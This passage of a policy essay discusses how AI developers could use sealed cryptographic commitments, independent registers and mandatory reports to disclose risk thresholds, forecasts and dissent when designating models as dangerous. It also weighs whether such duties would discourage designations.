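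Sometimes even the company has to trust a reviewer's findings. The US National Nuclear Security Administration runs Anthropic's nuclear and radiological tests. To protect sensitive nuclear information, it gives the company only high-level measurements and guidance. If such a test led to a designation, Anthropic would not have the full evidence to publish.

### How a sealed commitment would work

A company that keeps its thresholds or forecasts secret during testing can use a cryptographic fingerprint to prove later that it did not change them. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a hash function computes from a document. Changing a single letter of the document changes the string completely, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find another document that produces the same string. The company would publish the string before testing and the document afterwards.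 *Evaluation Cards* mentions this method for plans that a developer can't publish in advance.

A company can commit to a rule-out threshold without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash of the document that states it. But a short document is easy to guess. If it says only "our rule-out threshold is 60%", an outsider can hash that sentence with every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which hash matches. The company must therefore add a long random number to the document before hashing it, and reveal that number later.

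A company could also seal ten different forecasts and open only the one that turned out best. To prevent this, an independent body would have to keep a numbered register with one entry for each model and question. Sealing a document also proves only that it existed by a certain date, so a company could run its tests, choose convenient thresholds and then seal them. To prevent that, the company would have to register the sealed document before the final model was ready for testing, and disclose any tests it had already run on earlier versions.

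The remaining risk is that the company never opens the document. Milgrom's argument works well here, because readers know that the document exists and when the company promised to open it, so they can reasonably assume the worst if it stays sealed. The company could seal each item separately so that hazardous content in some items is no excuse for withholding the rest. It would then publish the forecast and the overall thresholds, and show the dangerous parts to a cleared reviewer, who would confirm that they matched what was sealed.

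Sealed forecasts would suit precautionary designations well. On the day it announced a designation, a company could seal its probability estimate for the risk and the results it expected from the next round of tests. The forecast would not affect headlines or customers, but people could still score it a year later. Readers would not have the number when they most wanted it, though, so a public range would be better if the company were willing to give one.

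### Whether disclosure would discourage designations

The most serious objection to publishing all this is that companies might stop designating models. A company that publishes a 5% chance that its model would help someone build a biological weapon invites alarming headlines, and if an attack happens, lawyers will quote the figure and any dissent the company published. The company could avoid these problems by quietly clearing the model instead.

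These costs could have a large effect because a company bears them itself. In the earlier invented example, a company that counted only 1% of the prevented harm had a cut-off of 25%. If designating the model also exposed the company to $50 million in legal costs, the same amount it paid for the safeguards, the cut-off would double to 50%.

This is a good argument against a duty that applies only to designated models. If the company had to publish the same information about every model it tested, including those it cleared, it would bear much of the extra cost whichever decision it made. The cut-off in the example would return to 25% if the legal costs were equal. They might be higher for cleared models, since a jury would probably be less forgiving of a company that had seen a 5% risk and added no safeguards.

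A company might test less so that it has less to disclose, so it should also have to list the standard tests it did not run and explain why. Staff might also be less candid if they expect the company to publish their objections. Publishing the number of objections and the reasons for them, without names, would reduce this problem, though perhaps not in a team of three, where colleagues could guess who objected.

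The objection that the reports take too much work to write is weaker. In sample answers drafted for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Large developers also have to write risk reports for other purposes. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a common format meant to satisfy California's law, New York's law and the EU's code of practice together. It points out that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, so a rule requiring disclosure only at release would come too late for some risks.

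Requiring complete disclosure could also delay safeguards if a company had to finish its report before acting. The company should be able to designate a model immediately, with a short notice and a rough range, and publish the rest by a fixed date. A month would be realistic, since OpenAI published its system card for Astra 27 days after the notice.
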